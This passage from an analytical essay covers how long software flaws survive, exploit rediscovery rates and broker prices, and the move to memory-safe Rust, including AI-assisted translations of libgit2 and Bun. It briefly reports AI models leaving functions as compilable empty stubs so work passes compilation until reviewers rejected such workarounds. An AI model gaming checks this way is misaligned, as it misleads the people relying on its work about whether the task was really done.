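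In other cases, nobody had tested the code in the right way. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined the five longest-lived flaws among those whose origin people had traced by hand. Four were memory errors in the Linux kernel, each about 13 years old, two of them in USB drivers. A driver gets its input from a device, so a fuzzer has to imitate one. Researchers using the kernel fuzzer syzkaller reported one batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019. A different tool that emulated USB devices then found more, in kernel versions that the tool's developers described as "already extensively fuzzed".

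A fuzzer can run faulty code many times without detecting the error if the error doesn't crash the program. Anthropic lists one such error in the cryptographic library wolfSSL but doesn't give its age. Encrypted messages often carry a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering, but one wolfSSL function decrypted messages without checking it. Genuine messages still decrypted correctly, so only a test that sent an altered message and expected a rejection would have revealed the error. In Firefox, a website's process could send the privileged parent process any image to decode as wallpaper. This is harmless until someone finds a bug in the image decoder, and a tool can flag it only if it distinguishes the trusted process from the untrusted one.

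A long-lived flaw can also be ordinary. FreeBSD, another operating system, had a simple buffer overflow in its network code for 17 years. Mythos Preview wrote an attack that used it to take full control of a machine without logging in. A flyingpenguin blog post critical of Anthropic, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, says MIT fixed the same mistake in its own copy of the code in 2007. FreeBSD imported an uncorrected copy the following year.

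The model may have merely retrieved the old fix from its training data, as the blog concludes, but the fix's existence doesn't prove that it did. Either way, anyone who compared the two copies after 2008, including an attacker, could have found the flaw. FreeBSD's developers may have assumed that others had already checked the code they were importing, though the blog doesn't show what they believed.

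### How researchers estimate a flaw's age

Anthropic and Mozilla chose these examples partly because they are striking, so they don't show how long a typical flaw lasts. Measuring that requires finding the change that created each flaw, which developers rarely record. Alexopoulos and colleagues automated this search for 11 large open-source projects written in C or C++. For each flaw, they used the project's version history to find when someone had last changed the lines around the fix.

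In `read_name`, the complete repair adds a check between the line that reads `len` and the line that copies the data. Suppose a developer wrote the first line in 2010, and another renamed a variable in the second in 2018. The method averages the two dates and gives 2014, although the flaw has existed since 2010. Single estimates can therefore be wrong by years, but many of the errors cancel out in an average. On 1,171 flaws with known origins, the estimates were on average only 117 days too long, so the researchers report averages for groups of at least 20 flaws.

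The researchers obtained lifetimes for 5,436 flaws. The mean was about four years and the median three. The table shows their figures for some of the projects, converted from days.

| Project | Mean lifetime in years | Median lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| tcpdump | 8.7 | 8.9 |

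The lifetimes of the vulnerabilities roughly follow an exponential curve, so about 9 percent should last more than ten years. Memory errors lasted no longer than other kinds of flaw within the same project.

Other studies give different figures, partly because they date flaws differently. GitHub found that flaws often go undetected for more than four years, according to Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years*. Half the flaws studied in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* remained unfixed for more than a year.

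### Why the true lifetimes are longer

All these studies count only the flaws that people have found. Suppose 100 flaws enter a program in 2000 and take ten years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery every year. By the end of 2004, people will have found about 39 of them, after an average of 2.3 years. A study done then would report an average of 2.3 years instead of ten because it would leave out the other 61 flaws.

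Incomplete histories shorten the estimates further. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, dates no Firefox flaw earlier than March 2011, when Firefox 4 came out, and stops in 2020, so it would have recorded the XSLT bug as nine years old at most. Alexopoulos and colleagues left out hand-traced kernel flaws that predate the kernel's current version history.

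Among kernel flaws whose origins were traced by hand, the average age at the time of the fix rose by about 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. This may mean that developers were working through a stock of old flaws, or that they were adding new ones as fast as they fixed old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because the ages remained exponentially distributed. But part of the rise would appear either way, because the oldest flaw a study can date gets a year older every year.

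### Whether old code improves

Eric Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of vulnerability discovery in three of the four operating systems he studied. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter tested his result on OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*, reasoning that if even its developers were making no progress, others probably weren't either. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one by hand to the version that introduced it.

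Of these vulnerabilities, 87 were already present when the study began. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Only one of the seven models tested fitted the data. It estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws, and that the expected time between reports had risen from 20 days to 42. The model describes much the same slow, logarithmic progress that Brady and colleagues had predicted for large programs.

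Finding flaws was slow in practice too. Half of the old flaws that people reported took at least 2.6 years to find, counting only from the start of the study. Old code still made up 61 percent of the system in 2005 and contained 62 percent of the reported flaws, so it wasn't obviously safer per line than newer code.

The drop in reports could also mean that people were searching less. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of search effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fewer reports may therefore reflect fewer people at work, although fewer flaws would also need fewer people to fix them.

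Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 flaws, and added 1,630 from Firefox. In both programs, newer releases had fewer known flaws per line of code than older ones. This is limited evidence of improvement, because people had less time to find flaws in the newer releases. By 2020, they had had two decades to search a 1999 release but only about a year to search a 2019 one. Shi and colleagues note this problem for the last few releases, but it affects earlier ones too, because many flaws last for years. The decline that Ozment and Schechter found doesn't have this problem, because they followed one fixed set of code over time.

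In another sign of progress, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code was younger on average than other code, and that in some projects, such as Chromium, the difference was growing. They think some of the older code may be maturing, meaning that people no longer find flaws there. They saw no effect on the lifetimes of kernel memory errors after modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016, but this is weak evidence against fuzzing. The study didn't count most of the more than 3,000 kernel bugs that syzkaller had found and developers had fixed, because those bugs never received CVE numbers.

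### How far to trust a clean record

Security specialists were already arguing in 2006 about how well a program's past bugs predict its security. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) wrote that a long list of past bugs does not make a program less secure than others today. He preferred to consider who had audited the program, how thoroughly, and how complicated its latest flaws were. Crispin Cowan replied on the same mailing list that past performance is one of the best predictors available, and that a program's security changes only when some outside factor does, such as a new maintainer.

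A much better search tool is a different kind of outside factor, because it makes existing flaws easier to find without changing the code. The OpenBSD network flaw existed for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for nearly all of the longer period that Shi and colleagues studied. Reports of old flaws were falling, and OpenBSD was probably becoming safer against the searchers of the time, but nobody could tell from those reports how many flaws a new kind of searcher would find. Christey's questions are more useful here, because a clean audit by people and fuzzers is little evidence that the code is free of flaws that only a language model is likely to notice.

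These lifetimes also end when developers fix a flaw, even if someone discovered it earlier. An attacker may have known about some of these flaws for years without that appearing in the public record.

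## Exploit lifetimes, rediscovery rates and prices

An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to attack a program. Governments, criminals and their suppliers keep exploits for flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about. If finding and fixing bugs makes attacks more expensive, these secret exploits should stop working sooner, defenders should find the same flaws more often, and replacement exploits should cost more. A count of fixed bugs can't measure these effects, because most of those bugs may never have been useful to attackers.

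### A private stock of 207 exploits

The best data on exploit lifetimes come from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. RAND, a US research institute, gained access to the group's records and calls the group BUSBY. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 of BUSBY's exploits from 2002 to 2016. They think these exploits resemble those a technically advanced state might hold.

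Ablon and Bogart measured how long it took, for 127 exploits with usable dates, from when BUSBY discovered the flaw to when someone else publicly disclosed it. They used survival analysis so that they could include flaws that were still secret when the study ended. They estimated that a quarter of the exploits became public within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 years and three-quarters within 9.5 years. The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

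Exploits lasted an average of 6.5 years for open-source programs and 6.9 years for closed-source ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. This fits Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

A shorter life doesn't necessarily hurt exploit sellers. One team told the researchers that it preferred its flaws to disappear after about 18 months, so that customers would buy new ones.

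Ablon and Bogart also calculated a collision rate. According to Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they divided the 14 years into one-year periods, counted how much of BUSBY's stock other people had disclosed by the end of each, removed those exploits, and carried the rest into the next period. The median was 5.76 percent a year. With 90-day periods the median was 0.87 percent, and with all 14 years as a single period the rate was 40 percent.

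### Duplicate reports to Chrome, Firefox and Android

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for flaws that two different parties had reported to the same project. They used only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
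| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The rediscovery rate for OpenSSL is probably too low. Two groups independently discovered Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other, but the project's records list only one. Someone connected with OpenSSL also said that an open-source project may release a patch within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

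These figures come from a revised version of the study. In the first version, Herr and colleagues counted some duplicates that Google's fuzzing system had generated by itself. After they checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. They had also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year might be flaws that the US government knew about and kept secret. They withdrew this calculation because no public research shows how such flaws differ from others.

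### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from RAND's arithmetic. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk of disclosure is constant, the share that becomes public in a year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5 percent

This is more than twice the published 5.76 percent, although both figures come from BUSBY's records. The two calculations cover somewhat different sets of exploits, and the yearly count includes exploits that BUSBY found only weeks before the period ended. The median also does not reflect years in which many exploits became public together. With 30-day periods it falls to zero, even though 40 percent of the exploits eventually became public. The survival estimate is therefore the better guide to how quickly BUSBY lost its exploits, and it lies within the range Herr and colleagues found for the three larger programs.

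The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the studies measured different things. RAND compared one group's secret finds with everything that became public. Herr and colleagues compared public reports with each other. Few people report a flaw that is already fixed, so they could detect a duplicate only if it arrived before the patch. A secret flaw can be rediscovered much later, and their method misses those rediscoveries. More than 60 percent of the duplicates they observed in Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report.

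Flaws that people report to a vendor may be easier to find than those an intelligence agency would keep. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1 percent in the next severity category. Researchers also follow each other's work, so some duplicates may not be independent discoveries.

Neither study compares two secret stockpiles. The closest public evidence comes from US National Security Agency tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one (20 percent) had already been detected in attacks and patched by the vendor. Five flaws are far too few for a reliable rate.

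### The chance of removing an attacker's exploit

Suppose an attacker has one secret exploit and defenders fix flaws without knowing which one the attacker uses. If the yearly chance that they fix that flaw is *p*, the chance that they have fixed it after *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses RAND's 5.76 percent as the low rate and Android's 21.9 percent as the high one.

| Years | Exploit lost at the low rate | Exploit lost at the high rate |
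|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 22% |
| 3 | 16% | 52% |
| 5 | 26% | 71% |
| 10 | 45% | 92% |

An attacker can rely on a single exploit for years at the low rate, but needs a few spares at the high rate. If the attacker has three independent exploits for the same program, the chance of losing all of them within three years is 14 percent at the high rate and less than half a percent at the low rate.

If defenders searched ten times as fast, the last row of the table would apply after one year. Mozilla was fixing Firefox flaws about ten times as fast in November 2026 as in 2025. If its chance of finding a flaw that an attacker holds has grown in proportion, a yearly risk of 6 percent has become 45 percent. The real increase may be smaller, because attackers choose flaws that are useful and likely to stay hidden. RAND's data end in 2016, but a new study of exploit lifetimes could measure the increase.

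### What brokers offer

Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. In an early price list, the broker Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for an attack on Chrome and $100,000 for one on Android, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. Its highest offer later reached $2.5 million. SecurityWeek compared this with $3 million from Crowdfense and $20 million from Operation Zero, two other brokers. In 2024 Crowdfense raised its prices, and 9to5Mac reported offers of $5 million to $7 million for breaking into iPhones. ForkLog puts Crowdfense's maximum for Android at $5 million.

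The lists may not describe the same product, so the apparent fiftyfold increase for Android is uncertain. Crowdfense's highest offers are for taking over a phone without any action by its owner, which can require exploiting several flaws in sequence. ForkLog attributes part of the rise to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shorten an exploit's useful life, and part to brokers having more money.

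List prices are weak evidence of what an exploit costs to produce. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the labour for one exploit cost only about $30,000, assuming a salary of $150,000 plus 40 percent in overheads, about 21 working days to find the flaw, and 16 to build the exploit. The estimate leaves out equipment and failed searches. They conclude that most of the price comes from scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer. For example, the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into one iPhone that it urgently wanted to open.

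Exclusivity raises prices too, and Zerodium required sellers to offer their flaws to nobody else. A high advertised maximum also attracts sellers and publicity, even if the broker rarely pays it. But according to blkstone's notes, *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017), one firm told RAND that it charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices. Operation Zero's chief executive said that his competitors probably paid more than the prices on their outdated lists.

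Prices also differ greatly between targets. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) collected public price lists in early 2026 and found that Crowdfense offered much less for edge devices, such as routers and VPN gateways, than for other targets. Yet Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers attacks that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates, reports that espionage groups deliberately attack these devices. High prices for iPhone exploits therefore don't show that attackers in general face high costs.

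A buyer's yearly cost depends on an exploit's price and its rediscovery rate. Replacing a $5 million exploit costs an average of $288,000 a year at the low rate in the table and $1.1 million at the high one. In a later report on a US military programme, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost $125 million to $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide partly because it is uncertain how long flaws survive. RAND also found that phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days.

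TrendAI's survey in early 2026 still used Crowdfense's 2024 programme, so these lists can't show how the newest AI models have affected prices. Even current lists would be hard to interpret, because AI helps defenders remove flaws, which should make exploits scarcer, but also helps sellers find new flaws. If the two effects cancelled out, prices would stay the same.

### From disclosure to attack

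Google's researchers found that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Negative numbers mean that attacks began before a patch was available.

This average combines attacks that come before a patch with attacks that come after it. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is −7 days. It can therefore fall because attackers use more zero-days, have known about them for longer, or exploit patched flaws sooner. A few very early attacks can make the average negative even if most attacks follow the patch.

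Attackers can exploit the same flaw both as a zero-day and after a patch is released. Help Net Security describes a case, apparently in Microsoft's document-sharing software SharePoint, in which at least two groups used a flaw as a zero-day and three more began using it after the patch came out.

The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, a security company, focuses on newly disclosed flaws rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity. Rapid7 confirmed attacks on seven of these flaws in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. Better detection may explain part of the increase. These aren't counts of zero-days, because some attacks may have started after the patch.

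Rapid7 (2026) also measured how long the US cybersecurity agency CISA took to add a flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. CISA may list a flaw some time after attacks begin, so these figures are only a rough guide to attackers' speed.

AI is unlikely to explain most of this decline, because Google's average had already reached −1 day in 2024, well before the models that found so many flaws in 2026. The newer models may speed up attacks further by making exploits cheaper. Anthropic estimates that turning a recently disclosed flaw into a working exploit costs about $2,000. Under Ablon and Bogart's assumptions, a person needed about 16 working days, costing roughly $12,700, to build an exploit for a known flaw. The comparison is rough, because some flaws are harder to exploit than others and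 a published patch makes an exploit easier to build.

Low exploit prices matter most for flaws that attackers used to ignore. In 2025 Rapid7 confirmed attacks on only 0.8 percent of newly disclosed severe flaws. Many of the others may have been useless to attackers, but some may have been useful but not worth weeks of a specialist's time.

### Rediscovery between AI systems

If defenders' and attackers' models tend to find the same flaws, scanning should remove more secret exploits than the older rediscovery rates suggest. DARPA's competition provides some evidence of overlap. The seven teams' counts add up to 203 flaws, but at most 79 were different, including the real flaws that nobody had planted. On average, at least two and a half teams found each flaw. That overlap is far higher than Herr and colleagues observed, but the teams searched the same code in the same few days, through the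 same harnesses.

Ordinary projects provide less evidence about rediscovery. All the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger came from one finder, so Herr and colleagues would not have counted them as rediscoveries. Mozilla's advisories don't show which flaws both Mozilla and OpenAI found.

Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for AI systems in 2026. Anthropic cited rediscovery when it shortened its disclosure deadlines, but gave no rate. Researchers could calculate one by repeating Herr and colleagues' study on Mozilla's bug tracker, which links duplicate reports. That rate would cover only reported flaws.

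### Cheap attacks on published flaws

Attacks on published flaws have become faster, and Anthropic's estimate suggests they are becoming cheaper too. The evidence that secret exploits are becoming more expensive is much weaker. Phone exploit prices have risen, but mostly before the AI scans of 2026, and the data on exploit lifetimes are a decade old. AI may also have made it cheaper to find secret flaws. Ablon and Bogart's assumptions imply about $17,000 in labour to find a single exploitable flaw. Anthropic's whole search of OpenBSD cost at most slightly more than that and produced dozens of findings, although many may not be exploitable.

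This difference matters for hardening through public patches. Suppose a release fixes 100 flaws, ten of which attackers already knew. Attackers lose those ten on machines that install the release immediately, but on machines not yet updated they keep the ten and can use the patch to work out the other 90. If each exploit costs $2,000, all 90 would cost $180,000, and attackers need only the few that suit their targets.

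Firefox users are fairly well protected, because most receive updates automatically. Companies that take months to install a new version of a library may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaws, because attackers can build exploits from the patch. Rescorla raised the same objection in 2004, when building one still took an expert's time. The danger lasts until a machine is updated, so it is permanent on devices that never are.

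Developers can remove a flaw without drawing attention to it. Some of BUSBY's exploits stopped working because developers had rewritten the code for other reasons, without knowing that it contained a vulnerability. No one published an advisory showing attackers where to look in older versions, although someone comparing the old and new code might still have found the flaw.

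## Moving to memory-safe languages

When developers rewrite code in a memory-safe language, the compiler and the checks it inserts exclude nearly all memory errors, including those nobody has found. This guarantees only memory safety, but it takes far less work than formal verification because programmers don't have to write a specification or a proof.

### How Rust excludes memory errors

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference must not outlive the value. While one reference is able to change the value, no other reference to it may be in use. These four lines break that last rule:

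```rust
let mut table = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &table[0];
table.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `first` refers to a place inside the table. Adding a fourth number may force the table to move to a larger piece of memory, and `first` would then point to memory the program has released. Firefox's 20-year-old XSLT bug was the same kind of error. Rust's compiler rejects the four lines because `push` changes the table while `first` is borrowing it.

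The same rule prevents data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. To let several threads change the same data, a Rust programmer has to protect it, for instance with a lock that admits one thread at a time. Threads can still interfere with each other without a data race. If two of them check a bank balance before either withdraws money, they can overdraw the account.

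The compiler can handle large programs because it checks one function at a time. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, note that a function's signature, the line that declares its inputs and outputs, contains everything other code needs to know for memory safety. The tradeoff is that the compiler rejects some correct programs. It often can't tell whether an array index will be valid, which is why Rust also needs run-time checks like those in `read_name`. Stopping the program when a check fails can also do damage. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, blames a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare on Rust code that stopped because an expected value was missing.

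In an `unsafe` block, programmers can do things that the compiler can't check, such as following a raw memory address or calling a C function. Most of Rust's other rules still apply there, but a mistake can corrupt memory that safe code uses elsewhere. Rust's memory-safety guarantee therefore depends on every unsafe block being correct, including those in libraries. Like the compiler, these blocks are part of the trusted computing base.

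### Fewer memory flaws in Android

Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent in 2025.

Memory flaws' share would also fall if other flaws became more common, so the counts are more informative. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory flaws for 2019. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114 while the total fell by half, so the entire improvement came from having fewer memory flaws.

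Rust can't explain the whole decline. The security company ThreatDown cites a figure of 85 memory flaws for 2022, so about three-quarters of the decline had happened by then. Yet Vander Stoep's figures show very little new Rust code in Android between 2020 and 2022. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, may explain part of the early decline, and Google thinks its work on making the C and C++ code safer may have helped.

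Flaws per line of code give more direct evidence about Rust. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a very small sample, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of at most about 1.1 per million, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

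However, people have had much longer to find flaws in Android's C and C++ code, and programmers wrote some of it before modern testing tools existed. Vander Stoep also doesn't explain how Google calculated the historical figure. The advantage may therefore be smaller than a thousandfold, but it would still be impressive unless these differences accounted for a factor of several hundred.

Vander Stoep also compares new Rust with new C++, so differences in the code's age don't distort the comparison. Developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review. Developers withdraw changes for many reasons, so Rust may prevent more than memory errors. Many of the same people wrote code in both languages, but the work was not assigned at random, and the Rust changes may have been easier.

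### Whether old code can be left alone

Google doesn't plan to rewrite all of Android's old C and C++. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it argues that the returns on rewriting "diminish over time as code gets older". The reasoning is that people keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code. With an average lifetime of *L* years, the share of flaws left after *t* years follows the same curve as in the earlier models of bug-finding:

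e^(−t/L)

Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to memory-safe languages. With an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, memory flaws fell sharply even though the program ended with more unsafe code than at the start.

The result depends heavily on *L*. The next table shows how many times more undiscovered flaws new code should have than old code for three values of *L*. Google uses 2.5 years for Android and Chromium, the average in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study is about 4.1 years, and ten years is an assumption for comparison.

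| Average lifetime of a flaw | 5-year-old code | 10-year-old code | 20-year-old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 7.4 | 55 | 3,000 |
| 4.1 years | 3.4 | 11 | 130 |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Measured lifetimes leave out undiscovered flaws, so the lower rows may be closer to the truth. The decline also slows if some flaws are much harder to find than others. The formula also assumes that the old code started no worse than today's. In OpenBSD, old code had about as many reported flaws per line as the rest of the system.

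Firefox allows a rough test with AI searchers. About half of the flaws that Mozilla fixed on 27 October 2026 were already in a version released a little over three years earlier. If Mozilla adds flaws at a steady rate and searchers are equally likely to find old and new ones, this implies an average lifetime of about four and a half years. This suggests that flaws become rarer with age, but more slowly than Google assumed.

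Better AI bug-finding should eventually strengthen Google's argument, because it helps remove old flaws sooner, but in the meantime it also helps attackers. Old code that nobody maintains doesn't get safer with age, so it would benefit most from a rewrite, but it also has the fewest people available to do one.

### Memory errors in Rust code

Android's one potential vulnerability in Rust was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Vander Stoep reports that Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would also have stopped an attack, though not every Android device uses it. Scudo places inaccessible memory around large buffers, so writing past the end crashes the program.

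The bug was in unsafe code, which makes up about 4 percent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If these lines were as faulty as Google's historical C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory flaws. Google has found one, perhaps because unsafe blocks are usually small and reviewers examine them more carefully.

The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel came in December 2025. It affects a new version of Binder, the driver through which different parts of Android communicate. Binder keeps some of its data in a linked list, where each entry points to the ones before and after it. According to OSV's record *CVE-2025-68260*, one function moved the entries to a temporary list and worked through them without holding the lock. Meanwhile, another thread could use an unsafe operation to remove one of those entries as if it were still in the original list, so that both threads changed the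 same pointers at once. The repaired function takes entries directly from the original list.

The first CVE in the Linux kernel's Rust code is a data race, which safe Rust would have prevented. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* says attackers can't use it to steal data or take over a machine. That may be right, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-51673 · Linux · Linux Kernel* (2025) describes corrupted memory, which can sometimes do more than cause a crash. Kernel developers announced the flaw with more than 150 others in C code. The kernel contains far more C than Rust, so those numbers can't show which language has more flaws per line.

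### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

Rewriting old code by hand is expensive. Wallach, who manages DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. TRACTOR, which began in June 2025 with six teams, aims to automate the work. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, which describes one team's approach, points out that older automatic translators produce only unsafe Rust, so the result is no safer than the original C.

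According to Wallach, showing that a translation behaves like the original is harder than producing the translation. His example is a C program that greets the user by name and may crash if the user gives no name. A Rust version could reproduce the crash or print an empty name. Nobody wrote down what the program should do, so a translator can't tell from the original code which is right.

Arvinte and Cornelius, who work on the programme at Intel, built IDEAS, a tool that translates C to Rust one function or data structure at a time. It connects the new Rust to the remaining C and runs the project's tests on the combined program. If a test fails, IDEAS translates that part again. On 80 C projects of up to 3,000 lines, the translations passed every test in 75 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 70 with GPT-5.4. The tests cover only behaviour that the C language defines, so they don't require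 the translation to preserve memory errors.

The researchers also translated libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, with an example program that uses it. The translation of 112,000 lines cost about $2,500, and they deliberately left out the tests. The result compiled without any unsafe code, but commands such as `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place, the translation compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents. Elsewhere, the model had left functions as empty stubs, which still compile.

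Repairing the translation took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 in model costs. Afterwards, `git blame` produced the same output as the original on Git's own repository, and a benchmark script ran without crashing. This is good evidence that repairing such a translation takes little work and money, but comparing the output of one command on one repository leaves most of the library's behaviour untested.

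Many C projects have few tests, so the researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to write some for 68 small libraries. Its tests covered a median of 91 percent of branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. They guided the translations as effectively as expert-written tests did. However, if a model takes the C program's output as the correct answer, its tests will also preserve the program's logic errors.

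A translated program can pass the tests used during translation and still be wrong, as a patch can. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Reboot first strips an interpreter down to a minimal working program and translates that. It then restores one group of features at a time and tests the whole program at each stage. All six translations passed every test the system had seen, but only 62 to 92 percent of the tests the researchers had withheld. When the researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into one interpreter and translated it, the memory errors among them disappeared. Reboot's translations therefore have much better memory safety than the originals, but they don't yet fully reproduce the originals' behavior.

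### The port of Bun

The largest example so far is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its original language, Zig, leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, as C does. The developers fuzzed Bun continuously and tested every change with AddressSanitizer, but they still kept finding memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he ported its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using an early version of Claude Fable 5:

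1. Sumner and the model wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. The model then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
2. After a trial with three files, up to 64 copies of the model translated the other files. Two further copies reviewed each change, seeing only the change itself and looking for reasons why it was wrong.
3. The model fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. At first it replaced some of the faulty functions with stubs, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.
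4. The model corrected the program until it passed Bun's own tests on all six supported platforms.

Bun's tests are in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, they made almost 1.4 million checks. The reviewers also caught mistakes that compiled without error. In one case, the new code released memory while another library was still using it, and would then have released it again.

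By July, the developers knew of 19 things that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust, and had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, one assertion contained a call that added a file to a list. Rust removes this kind of assertion from release builds, so the call disappeared too, and some web pages stopped updating while developers edited them. In another case, a mistake in the port exposed an old error in the Zig code that would have written past the end of an array, but Rust stopped the program instead.

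About 4 percent of the new code is in unsafe blocks, often because Bun calls C and C++ libraries. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so his assessment is not independent. But the new version is in use. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The port cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents a line, at Anthropic's standard prices, not counting Sumner's time.

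### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, proposes translating the open-source libraries that much other software depends on into memory-safe languages. It asks for $100 million to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030. To check the translations, the project would build a "validation engine" that compares old and new code with more than unit tests and fuzzing, and experts would then review the results. The proposal doesn't explain how this engine would work, although the comparison is the hardest part of the job.

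IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that each flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs another $4.8 million on average. At the resulting average of $27,000 per flaw, saving $2 billion would require about 740 memory flaws per million lines, not far below Google's historical figure for C and C++. But many of these libraries are old. If Google is right about five-year-old code, they would have 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws, and the savings would fall to between $270 million and $590 million. That would still exceed the project's cost, provided that users adopt the new libraries and IFP's other assumptions hold.

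### The flaws that remain

IFP expects attackers to turn to other weaknesses as memory errors become rarer. How many of those weaknesses would remain depends on the software. About 70 percent of the public CVEs from Anthropic's scans are memory errors, so moving that code to safe Rust would remove most of them. In Android, more than 80 percent of vulnerabilities are already something other than memory errors. NOVA's thousands of reports also included many missing permission checks, which a compiler can't detect because it has no information about who should have access to what.

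Programs that read files or network messages have the same problem. Wallach warns that other code makes security decisions based on their output, so incorrect output can be dangerous even without a memory error. For example, Rust would not prevent a web application from treating part of a visitor's name as a database command, which may let an attacker read or delete other people's data.

The remaining flaws may be less dangerous on average, since Google says memory errors tend to be more severe and easier to exploit remotely. The drop in the total number of flaws can therefore understate the benefit of Rust, and attackers may have fewer good options than before even though other flaws make up a growing share of the total.

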